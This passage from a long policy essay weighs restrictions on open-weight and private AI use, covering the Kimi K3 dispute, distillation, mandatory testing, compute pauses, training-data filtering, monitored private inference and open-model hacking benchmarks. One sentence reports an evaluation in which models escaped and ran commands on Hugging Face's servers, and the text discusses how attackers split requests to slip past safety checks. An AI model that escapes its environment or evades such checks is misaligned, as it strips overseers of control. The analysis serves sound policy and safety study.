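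Secrecy was the worst part of the original policy. A researcher who gets a refusal can try another provider, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may blame the experiment and waste months. Making the safeguard visible fixed this, but Anthropic still decides alone which research its customers may do, which leaves them in the kind of dependence that Pettit's theory condemns. The filter also covers distributed training, so people working on decentralised training, which needs similar software, might well trigger it. Users who depend on a hosted model may therefore be unable to use it to build a powerful alternative.

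The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the restriction but not the secrecy. It argues that Anthropic may refuse to help its competitors, whether its motive is safety, business or a little of both. That is reasonable for one company with several rivals, because customers can go elsewhere. It would be much harder to defend if the law had removed the alternatives. Anthropic's safeguard is therefore best understood as a warning about what suppression would allow, not as suppression itself.

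### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, by Lambert, ranks it as the strongest open model so far and estimates that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Moonshot soon had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computers to serve them.

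Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered measures including restricting trade with Chinese AI companies and making American firms liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of these measures, but some of those colleagues had since left. Truth on the Market recounts that on 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. Interconnects doubts that distillation contributed much to K3.

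Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on 24 July and signed by 25 companies and other organisations, urged the government not to restrict open weights. The signatories argued that open weights let businesses, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or becoming locked into one supplier. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They admitted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but said prohibition was the wrong response.

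By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic had not signed. Amodei answered in a statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban.

The letter makes a good case for competition, but it is mainly about organisations. A country could have a hundred competing AI companies, but if they all kept logs, individuals would still have no private access. Someone worried about the logging rule would also need the arguments about private thought.

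### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, made the charge of self-interest most directly. On 19 July he wrote that the leading closed companies "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that such companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not say which companies, so the claim is weak evidence against any one of them.

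The motive is at least plausible. A business that can download a good model is less willing to pay high prices for a hosted one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. In his statement, Amodei conceded that a ban on American firms using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, signed the letter, which is evidence against the idea that all closed-model companies want a ban, although signing a popular letter requires little commitment.

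Many signatories also gain from open weights. Axios notes that Nvidia benefits from every new model that creates demand for its chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that customers use to run open models. Hugging Face distributes the models, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back startups that want to avoid paying OpenAI for every request. Moonshot has its own reasons to release open weights. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that a company short of chips can reach more users by letting other firms run its model on their computers.

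Both sides have a financial interest, so motives cannot settle the dispute, but they are more useful for deciding which claims need outside evidence. A closed-model company that says open models are dangerous should let independent experts see its tests, and so should a chip company that says open models make everyone safer.

Governments can also discourage open models without banning them. Ball, who by July was working for OpenAI, predicted that the administration would come to see this as its best strategy. In a post that onusoz (2026) reproduces, he wrote that agencies could issue warnings, for instance about possible hidden backdoors in Chinese models, until regulated companies backed away, and that the warnings "needn't be that well justified". Suppressing models through poorly supported warnings would fail the test of public justification even if Chinese models did have backdoors.

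### Whether open weights spread power

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself give ordinary people power. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that a model also needs computers, further training, deployment and oversight, which only a few organisations can provide. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to go through a company that runs it. They can choose between companies, which is a real gain, but they are still customers, and the company they choose can still keep logs of their use.

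Open models also depend on chips that one government can withhold. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Twelve days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reported that one Chinese open-weight model due in November might not appear until 2027, and that the wait between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or longer. People can keep the models they have already downloaded, but they will get better ones only if somebody with enough chips chooses to give them away.

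A second worry is that open weights strengthen authoritarian states. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China releases open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on it. It compared them with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great cost. The comparison is only partly convincing, because China cannot switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer, although businesses that build around Chinese models may come to rely on the next release. Interconnects describes a less calculated start to the strategy, in which Chinese companies gave models away because they needed users and feedback. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly committed the country to open-source AI only in the week of K3's release.

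Any government can also use an open model against its own citizens. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the department could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department would not have needed a provider's permission to use an open-weight model. A company that controls its model can sometimes act as a check on the state, and so can a citizen with a local model. But a company's refusal lasts only as long as its management wants it to, and a government with enough money can train its own model.

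Ball's objection is economic. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball explains that AI companies have only a few months after releasing a frontier model to recover its cost before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Free models of nearly the same quality shorten that period, so investors put less money into the next model. In his July post, Ball argues that if open models came to dominate, the state might provide AI instead of companies selling it. He calls this "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". He says that while he was in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models at a subsidised price and give them away.

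Truth on the Market replies that free substitutes do not necessarily deter investment, citing Linux, a free operating system. Linux copies much of what Windows does, and it became the foundation of Android phones and much of cloud computing, while companies made money from what they built on top. But writing software costs much less than training a frontier model. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, asks who will pay for the hardware and energy, and notes that if open models rely on distillation, closed companies already pay much of the cost. Companies' willingness to fund Linux therefore does not show that they would fund open frontier models.

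Other supporters of open models accept much of Ball's forecast but draw the opposite conclusion. Lambert agrees that open weights will reduce investment in frontier AI, but welcomes this because it would give society more time to solve hard problems and keep any single company from having so much control. Tan and colleagues want publicly run AI to complement open models. Whether state provision is a dystopia depends largely on its terms. A government that paid for a model and published the weights would be providing something like a public library. If it instead offered AI only through its own website and kept the logs, it would have more power over its citizens than any of the companies Howard worries about.

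### Few holders or many

Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks wrote in August that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute". Howard would reply that anything that powerful is too powerful to leave to a few companies. Both could be right. If many people hold frontier AI, the danger depends on the worst of them, because one fanatic with a capable enough model might cause a disaster. The danger from a few holders depends on how far they are ahead of everyone else.

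Both dangers are small when models are weak. Nobody can take over or destroy a country with a program that writes mediocre essays, so there is no safety reason to limit access to it. People on different sides of the July dispute agreed that the danger from open weights was still limited. Ball wrote that models like K3 make the world slightly more dangerous, but not enough to notice. Lambert thought the harm would be relatively minor even if someone published the weights of Claude Mythos, a more capable model. Both expected the danger to grow as models improved.

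Lambert would prefer closed models to stay several months ahead of open ones. Companies and governments could then learn what new models can do, and prepare, before everyone had them. Ordinary people would still have models good enough to stop the companies from dominating them. This is an attractive compromise, but how well it works depends on the speed of progress. If, for illustration, AI doubled in usefulness every year, a model six months behind would be about 70% as useful as the best. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would leave the open model less than 2% as useful, and it would do little to protect its users from whoever controlled the best models.

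Kokotajlo is relaxed about open models in that situation, because the authorities would have far better systems. Those systems may protect a computer network against someone attacking it with an old model, but a virus made with an old model's help would be just as deadly to people without a vaccine. Spreading powerful AI widely is therefore easier to justify when the threat is hacking, where the people under attack can use it too, than when the threat is biological weapons, where one reckless user could do harm that millions of careful users could not undo.

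## Limiting dangerous models while protecting private use

A government that worries most about a single reckless user making a virus could restrict the few abilities that make a model dangerous and leave other private AI, such as programming assistants, alone. Supporters of this middle position accept limits on dangerous abilities, or on the enormous computers that produce them, but oppose policies that target privacy. They disagree about where to set the limits, and critics doubt that the limits would leave much worth running in private.

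### Amodei's three measures

The best-known version of this position is Amodei's statement on open weights, which Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to win permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights hardly affect this danger, because the worst model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. His second fear is that people will use AI for biological or computer attacks, or that a model will itself behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, but that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

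Amodei proposed three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a company build a much better model than its own chips would normally allow. And every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from startups and universities. He wants the question of whether open models are riskier to be settled by the tests "rather than be decided in advance". He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

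None of these measures requires anyone to see what a user types. They would still affect private users, because controls on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese companies that publish most of the best open models.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accuses Amodei of opposing a ban on open models while asking for restrictions that would keep them from being any good. Masnick argues that because a test would catch a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it, a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals. Masnick also worries that mandatory testing could become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford.

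One reply is that testing covers only the models developers submit. Until China agrees to testing, a Chinese company can publish a model that no outside tester has approved, and slowing that company down gives everyone else more time to prepare. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that defenders need a better model before attackers get theirs, because attackers with equally good models can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Testing would also not address Amodei's greatest fear, since an army would not submit its secret models.

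This reply is only partly convincing. It assumes that distillation makes a large difference, which Lambert doubted in the case of Kimi K3. It would also justify delaying every distilled model, including one that contains no information about viruses. A narrower policy would punish unauthorised distillation but let developers pay for permission. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests that the leading closed companies should sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. If a company complained of theft but refused to sell those rights at any price, Masnick's suspicion would look well founded.

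Masnick's worry about the cost of testing is easier to address. Amodei's exemption would protect most small developers, but not a startup that found a cheap way to build a capable model. A government could help that startup by paying for its tests.

### Rules for large machines and large companies

Some proposals avoid judging individual models. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rely first on legal liability, placed as close to the user as possible. In case liability is not enough, Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, considers giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years if AI started to look dangerously close to superintelligence.

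The pause would work through a special chip in industrial AI hardware. Each week the hardware would need new digital signatures from three international institutions, at least one of them with no military ties, and would stop if any of the three refused. The signatures would not name particular machines, so the institutions could not keep one country's computers running while they shut down another's. If a developer's share of the world's computing power stayed the same, a 99% cut in that power would stretch a three-month training run to 25 years.

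Buterin's scheme excludes consumer hardware because he does not want spy chips or forced off-switches in people's laptops. He also thinks the nuisance of collecting signatures every week would discourage governments from extending it to home computers. During a pause, most hosted services would shrink or close while people with local models could keep using them, so the scheme would tend to favour private AI rather than suppress it. The pause would address runaway AI but not terrorism, because people could still misuse models they had already downloaded.

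Buterin has kept to this approach. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that he said in March that a 90% to 99% cut in computing power would be better than Senator Sanders's proposed halt to AI data centres. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that in December he argued for public access to models alongside widely shared defences and international oversight, and against trusting one supposedly safe company to take a decisive lead.

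In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI. The rules would apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing, passed some threshold. Five to ten American firms were developing frontier AI when the paper was written. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company's procedures matter as much as its models. For example, a regulator might ask how the company guards its secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

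Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies because models are hard to define in law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation on each question. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled what counts as training. For example, if a run fails and the company restarts it from an earlier point, the law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice.

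A rule of this kind would leave hobbyists and ordinary users alone, which makes it attractive to people who care about private AI. But it would also miss a small company that published a dangerous model, and it would be hard to enforce against foreign developers. Buterin notes that DeepSeek's V3 model cost only about $6 million to train. The rule therefore suits dangers that first arise in expensive frontier models better than dangers that soon become cheap to create.

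### Using the time before a danger spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford to train them. But the cost of reaching any fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, falls rapidly once somebody has reached it. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

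She compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A government that tried to keep a fixed level of AI ability scarce forever would have to intrude on more and more people, with less and less success.

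Toner instead proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Before AI can help many people make viruses, governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and build factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. They could also train power station operators and repair the stations' software before AI can help many people hack them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), warning that the development and spread of AI become harder to control as the number of developers grows.

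Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for resilience, but Toner is more willing to delay the spread of models while defences are being prepared. She supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer, and thinks it valuable that frontier models stay private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Such a delay restricts private use temporarily, as a means to gain time, and the reason for it disappears once the defences are ready.

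The buffer may be too short. If open models trail the frontier by only a few months, a vaccine programme that takes years will not be ready in time. Toner admits that fast progress could defeat the strategy, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. She also says that the strategy does not address the danger of AI escaping human control, with which humanity has no experience. A government that adopted her approach would therefore need a deadline for each defence, since delaying open models without building defences would amount to suppression.

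Other proposals would make private AI more plentiful. Leading American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security without risking penalties. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting the safe harbour only to companies that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Hedlin would have the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, to be paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of safety and performance.

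Both plans would reward safe open models as well as stopping dangerous ones, which makes it easier to believe that safety is the motive. The antitrust plan has a drawback for people worried about concentrated power, because it would make it easier for companies that already dominate the market to cooperate. The schedule would have to be strict enough to make up for that. If companies could satisfy it with models too weak to compete with their own products, they would get the legal protection while giving the public little in return.

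### Intending a loss of privacy and foreseeing one

The moral basis of the middle position is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The usual modern example is of two pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will also kill people who live nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to terrify the enemy into surrendering. Many people think the first pilot may be justified and the second is not, even if both raids shorten the war equally.

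In its standard form, the doctrine permits an act with a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A testing rule can meet these conditions. Suppose it delays a popular open model by three months, and some people use a hosted model instead of running the open one privately. Their loss of privacy does not help the testers find anything, and the government would be glad to avoid it. The logging rule fails the third condition because it catches attackers by exposing otherwise private conversations.

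The middle position is more defensible if the doctrine only forbids governments from deliberately taking away the privacy of people they have no reason to suspect. It cannot forbid every deliberate invasion of privacy. Police who read a suspect's diary under a warrant do so deliberately, and most people accept this because the police have a reason to suspect that person. The narrower version still rules out the logging rule, because that rule applies to everyone.

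An official cannot escape the doctrine by claiming to intend only that records exist, not that anyone lose their privacy. The second pilot likewise cannot escape it by claiming to need the civilians only to appear dead until the war is over. Both excuses fail because nobody could carry out either plan without causing the harm. But it has proved difficult to say exactly how close an effect must be to the plan before it counts as intended, which philosophers call the problem of closeness.

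Good intentions are also not enough under some versions of the doctrine, which require people to reduce the side effect as far as they reasonably can, even if that means some sacrifice. The first pilot, for example, should attack at night if the neighbours work at the factory by day. Similarly, a government that expects its safety rules to reduce private use should spend money on ways to make private models safe. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thinks safety campaigners may support otherwise good policies that incidentally damage open weights, but should admit the damage openly and need not treat it as a selling point.

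### When a test becomes a ban

The most serious objection to the middle position is that a mandatory test with consequences bans the release of any model that fails. Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good, but Alexander observes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they all failed the test, Amodei's policy would eliminate the best open models without banning open models as a category.

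The objection is right about the models that fail. When a government forbids publishing a model that it would allow on a supervised service, it intends to keep people from having that model on their own computers, and this is how the rule prevents harm. Double effect therefore does not excuse the restriction as a side effect. The government has to show that the model is dangerous enough to justify it.

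It does not follow that the rule aims at privacy. One way to tell is to ask what a developer could do to comply.

| Rule | What would satisfy it | What people could still do in private |
|---|---|---|
| Logging rule | Recording every conversation | Nothing |
| Ban on open weights as a category | Publishing no new weights, however safe | Run the models they already have |
| Mandatory testing | Making the model safe enough to publish | Run every model that passes |
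| Pause on industrial hardware | Switching off large machines | Run models on their own computers |
| Duties on large developers | Better procedures inside the company | Run whatever the companies publish |

A developer could not satisfy the logging rule by improving a model. Under the testing rule, a developer who removed a model's knowledge of how to make viruses could publish the model, and people could then talk to it in private.

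Requiring open models to pass a safety test is defensible only if good models can pass. If no model better than a toy passed for several years, legislators would know that they had in effect banned capable open models, even if they had not meant to, and they would have to justify that ban. A test that rejects any model capable of giving any harmful answer would reject every useful model, so the test should measure whether a model makes serious attacks substantially easier.

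The people who run the test could also abuse it. Discussing the American government's review of new models, Lawfare warns that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer, and that passing might depend on a company's relations with the government. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. Applying the same standard of harm to hosted and open models, while accounting for the safeguards each can actually maintain, would also help.

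### Releasing a model and deploying it

Jeremy Howard offers a different answer to the objection in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), written for his research company Answer.AI. He argues that the law should regulate deploying a model but not releasing it. Releasing a model means giving other people its weights and code, while deploying it means building and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT. Howard's reason is that weights are only a list of numbers and cannot hurt anyone until somebody deploys them.

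Howard was writing about SB 1047, which used both words without defining them. An amendment to the bill would have left the original developer responsible for a modified model unless the modification used more than 25% of the computing used to train the original. Howard's example is Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that someone else retrained in about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen 2 had called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, but Dolphin described it as a sovereign state with a disputed status. The change shows how little control a developer has over a published model, even if most Western readers would welcome it. Developers would stop publishing models if the law made them responsible for every later version.

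Howard's distinction works well for businesses. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans has deployed it, and a regulator can inspect the whole system, including any human review. Howard also counts a company's internal use as deployment, so his rule could cover the OpenAI evaluation in which models escaped and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Covering such cases would address a gap in his earlier argument that development could not be harmful.

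The distinction works much less well for private use, because someone who runs a model at home has also deployed it. If the law regulates that person, officials will need a way to find out what people are running, which leads back towards the logging rule. If the law exempts home use, it does nothing to stop a terrorist with a laptop until the attack is under way. For the few models that could help kill thousands, a test before release intrudes less on privacy than a rule about deployment, because the government would examine one developer once instead of watching millions of users for years.

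### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Whether capable open models can pass a strict test depends largely on whether developers can make them safe in a way that lasts. Training a finished model to refuse harmful requests doesn't achieve this, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning tries to delete that knowledge, but researchers have found that a little further training can quickly bring it back.

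*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes an attempt to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start of training. The nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute removed material related to biological weapons from the training data for versions of an open model, replacing the most dangerous content with safe substitutes (Fortune, 2025). The models performed about as well as before on other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

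This is probably the most encouraging result for private AI, because the protection stays with the weights and doesn't require anyone to monitor the user. But the models were small, with about seven billion weights, and a well-funded group could train for longer. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation or through a search tool. Filtering therefore reduces what a model can teach, but doesn't necessarily make it less useful to someone who already has the right documents. A test for open models would need to include such documents, or it would pass models too easily.

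*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a finer filter that removes individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as the subject to filter out. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The effect grew with model size, which is reassuring because larger models are the greater worry. However, this figure doesn't measure how hard it would be for someone to teach the model medicine later.

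Medicine was a convenient choice for an experiment, but it also illustrates the harm crude filtering could do. If a developer removed medicine in order to remove virology, someone with a frightening diagnosis would lose the private adviser they most needed. A developer who fears failing the test has a strong reason to use the broadest filter, because it is the safest. A fair test would therefore need to check that a developer hasn't removed much more than it had to, or at least avoid rewarding the developer for doing so.

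*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tried to produce several models from one training run. Filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a developer who wanted one version for the public and another for a vetted virus laboratory would have to train both, at enormous expense. The paper's method, GRAM, gives the model separate modules for sensitive subjects. When a batch of training data concerns one of those subjects, GRAM directs what the model learns from it into the matching module. The developer can later switch that module off, or delete it before publishing the rest of the model.

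In his statement, Amodei mentions this work, a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, as a promising way to make open models safer. AE Studio says in its newsletter that the reduced model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information, even when attackers tried to train it back in. It also relays a proposal that America use this method to build the world's most capable open-weight model, removing the dangerous abilities before release. That would be good for private users if it worked at frontier scale, since they would still have the model's help with law, medicine and programming.

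Both methods are better at removing specific knowledge than general skill. A developer can identify documents about growing a particular virus, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Removing that skill would make the model bad at programming. So filtering might let open models pass a test for biological danger but still fail one for hacking, unless the testers accepted that defenders need the same ability.

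Modules also give their developer more control. A company could sell different abilities to different customers and decide who was trustworthy enough for the full version. For hosted models, this would deepen the dependence that worries Howard and others. The developer's control would matter much less for an open model with one dangerous module removed, because everybody would get the same weights and nobody could later take them away.

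### Checking purchases instead of conversations

A biological attack requires materials as well as advice. Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from companies, which can compare each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Toner includes such screening among the defences to build during the adaptation buffer, citing the rules in President Biden's order on AI.

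Screening DNA orders intrudes much less on privacy than monitoring AI does. It examines an order for physical goods, much as Mill's register recorded sales of poison, and reveals nothing about the customer's other thoughts. It also catches an attacker who got instructions from a hosted model, a textbook or a colleague. Under the necessity step of the proportionality test, a government that wanted to suppress private AI would have to explain why it had not required thorough DNA screening first.

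It is less certain how much protection screening gives. Toner suggests it as part of a rough outline and disclaims expertise in biosecurity. A screening rule covers only suppliers who obey it, so an attacker might look for a noncompliant supplier abroad or find a method that needs no suspicious order. Screening may also miss a sequence that resembles nothing on the list, and it is useless against hacking, which requires no delivery. It is therefore a good reason to restrict fewer models, but it does not justify publishing every model and relying on suppliers to catch misuse.

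### Private conversations with an automatic check

Some models will be too dangerous to publish even with filtering and DNA screening. Private inference offers a compromise, because people could use such a model without revealing their conversations to the company that runs it. The model would run in an enclave, beside a program that checks each request and blocks dangerous ones. The operator could still withdraw the model, or fix the program if somebody found a way around it.

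What happens after an alert matters a great deal. Suppose people hold ten million conversations a day, and ten of them come from would-be attackers. The check catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent conversations. It will flag about 10,000 innocent conversations a day along with the nine dangerous ones. If every alert went to the police, more than 99.9% of the reports would concern innocent people. If an alert only blocked the answer, those people would be inconvenienced, but nobody outside would learn what they had asked.

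Blocking without reporting would protect privacy, but nobody could then warn the police about a user who seemed about to attack a school. An attacker could also divide a project into many harmless-looking questions. To detect this, the check would have to keep track of earlier conversations, as OpenAI's August preview does when it looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The longer the check keeps this history, the more its alerts reveal, even if they contain only a category and a level of severity.

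Users would also need to know what the program was checking for. An enclave can prove which software it is running, so outside experts could examine the filter and users could confirm that nobody had replaced it with one that looked for political opinions. But publishing the whole filter might help attackers get round it. One solution would be to let independent inspectors see all of it and to publish the list of forbidden subjects, which should be short.

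A more ambitious idea is to build such checks into the chips. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes AI chips that could prove they were following agreed rules without revealing private information. Their designs would be open to inspection, and the chips would have to resist tampering, even by governments. Toner is pessimistic about using such features to stop terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement about advanced AI. Buterin's limit to industrial hardware is worth keeping, because the features would serve that purpose in large data centres without reaching anyone's private files, but in laptops they would become the hidden overseer that Doctorow warned about.

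Private inference gives people less independence than a local model does, because they need the operator's permission to use it and a government can order the operator to stop. It is therefore a poor replacement for all private AI, but a reasonable way to offer the few models that fail a fair test. Someone could consult one of those models privately about a rare disease and use an ordinary local model for everything else.

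## How much harm unmonitored AI use adds

Any restriction on private AI, from a mandatory test to a ban, has to be justified by harm that would not happen without private AI. If someone writes a fraudulent email with a local model but could have written an equally good one with ChatGPT or unaided, taking the local model away would not prevent the fraud.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it. For unmonitored AI, this means

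marginal risk = harm when people can use unmonitored models − harm when the same people have only hosted models, search engines and older tools.

How much harm unmonitored AI use adds depends partly on how well monitoring works elsewhere. Suppose 100 fraudsters use local models and each steals $10,000, for a total of $1 million. Without local models, 60 might switch to a hosted model and steal as much as before, 30 might write their own messages and steal half as much, and ten might give up. They would still steal $750,000, so the marginal risk of local models is $250,000. If the providers of hosted models caught 20 of the 60 who switched before they stole anything, the total without local models would fall to $550,000. The marginal risk would then be $450,000, even though fraudsters using local models would steal no more than before.

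Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. A researcher should describe the threat and the likely attackers, estimate how much of the harm happens without open models, list the existing defences, look for evidence that open models make matters worse, assess how easily the defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though this does not make them wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

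Choosing the wrong comparison can exaggerate the risk or hide it. A study that compares a local model with a search engine may find a large difference, but a government that suppressed local models would normally leave hosted ones available, and those might still provide much of the extra help. The opposite mistake is to compare each new open model only with the last one. If ten successive releases each raise the number of successful attacks by 5%, each looks nearly harmless, but together they raise it by 63%.

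### How far open models trail closed ones

A criminal who can get past a hosted model's safeguards has little reason to use a much worse local model. The gap between the two also determines how long it takes before anyone can use a new ability unobserved.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The researchers then looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two releases. They also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. They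 estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The best open-weight model they tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. During most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

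Other testers have found similar gaps. They include the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability and reports a separate measurement for hacking in its *Data Insights*.

| Tester | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
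|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, in October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may understate the gap because companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased, as Edwards and Emberson (2026) point out in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The October figure does not show that open models have fallen further behind, since Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

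Open models can also be much less capable than closed ones even when they trail by only a few months. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match them. The next strong open model, Kimi K3, had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

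However, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if someone told it to and gave it access to their networks. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no staff or security software responded to the attack and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

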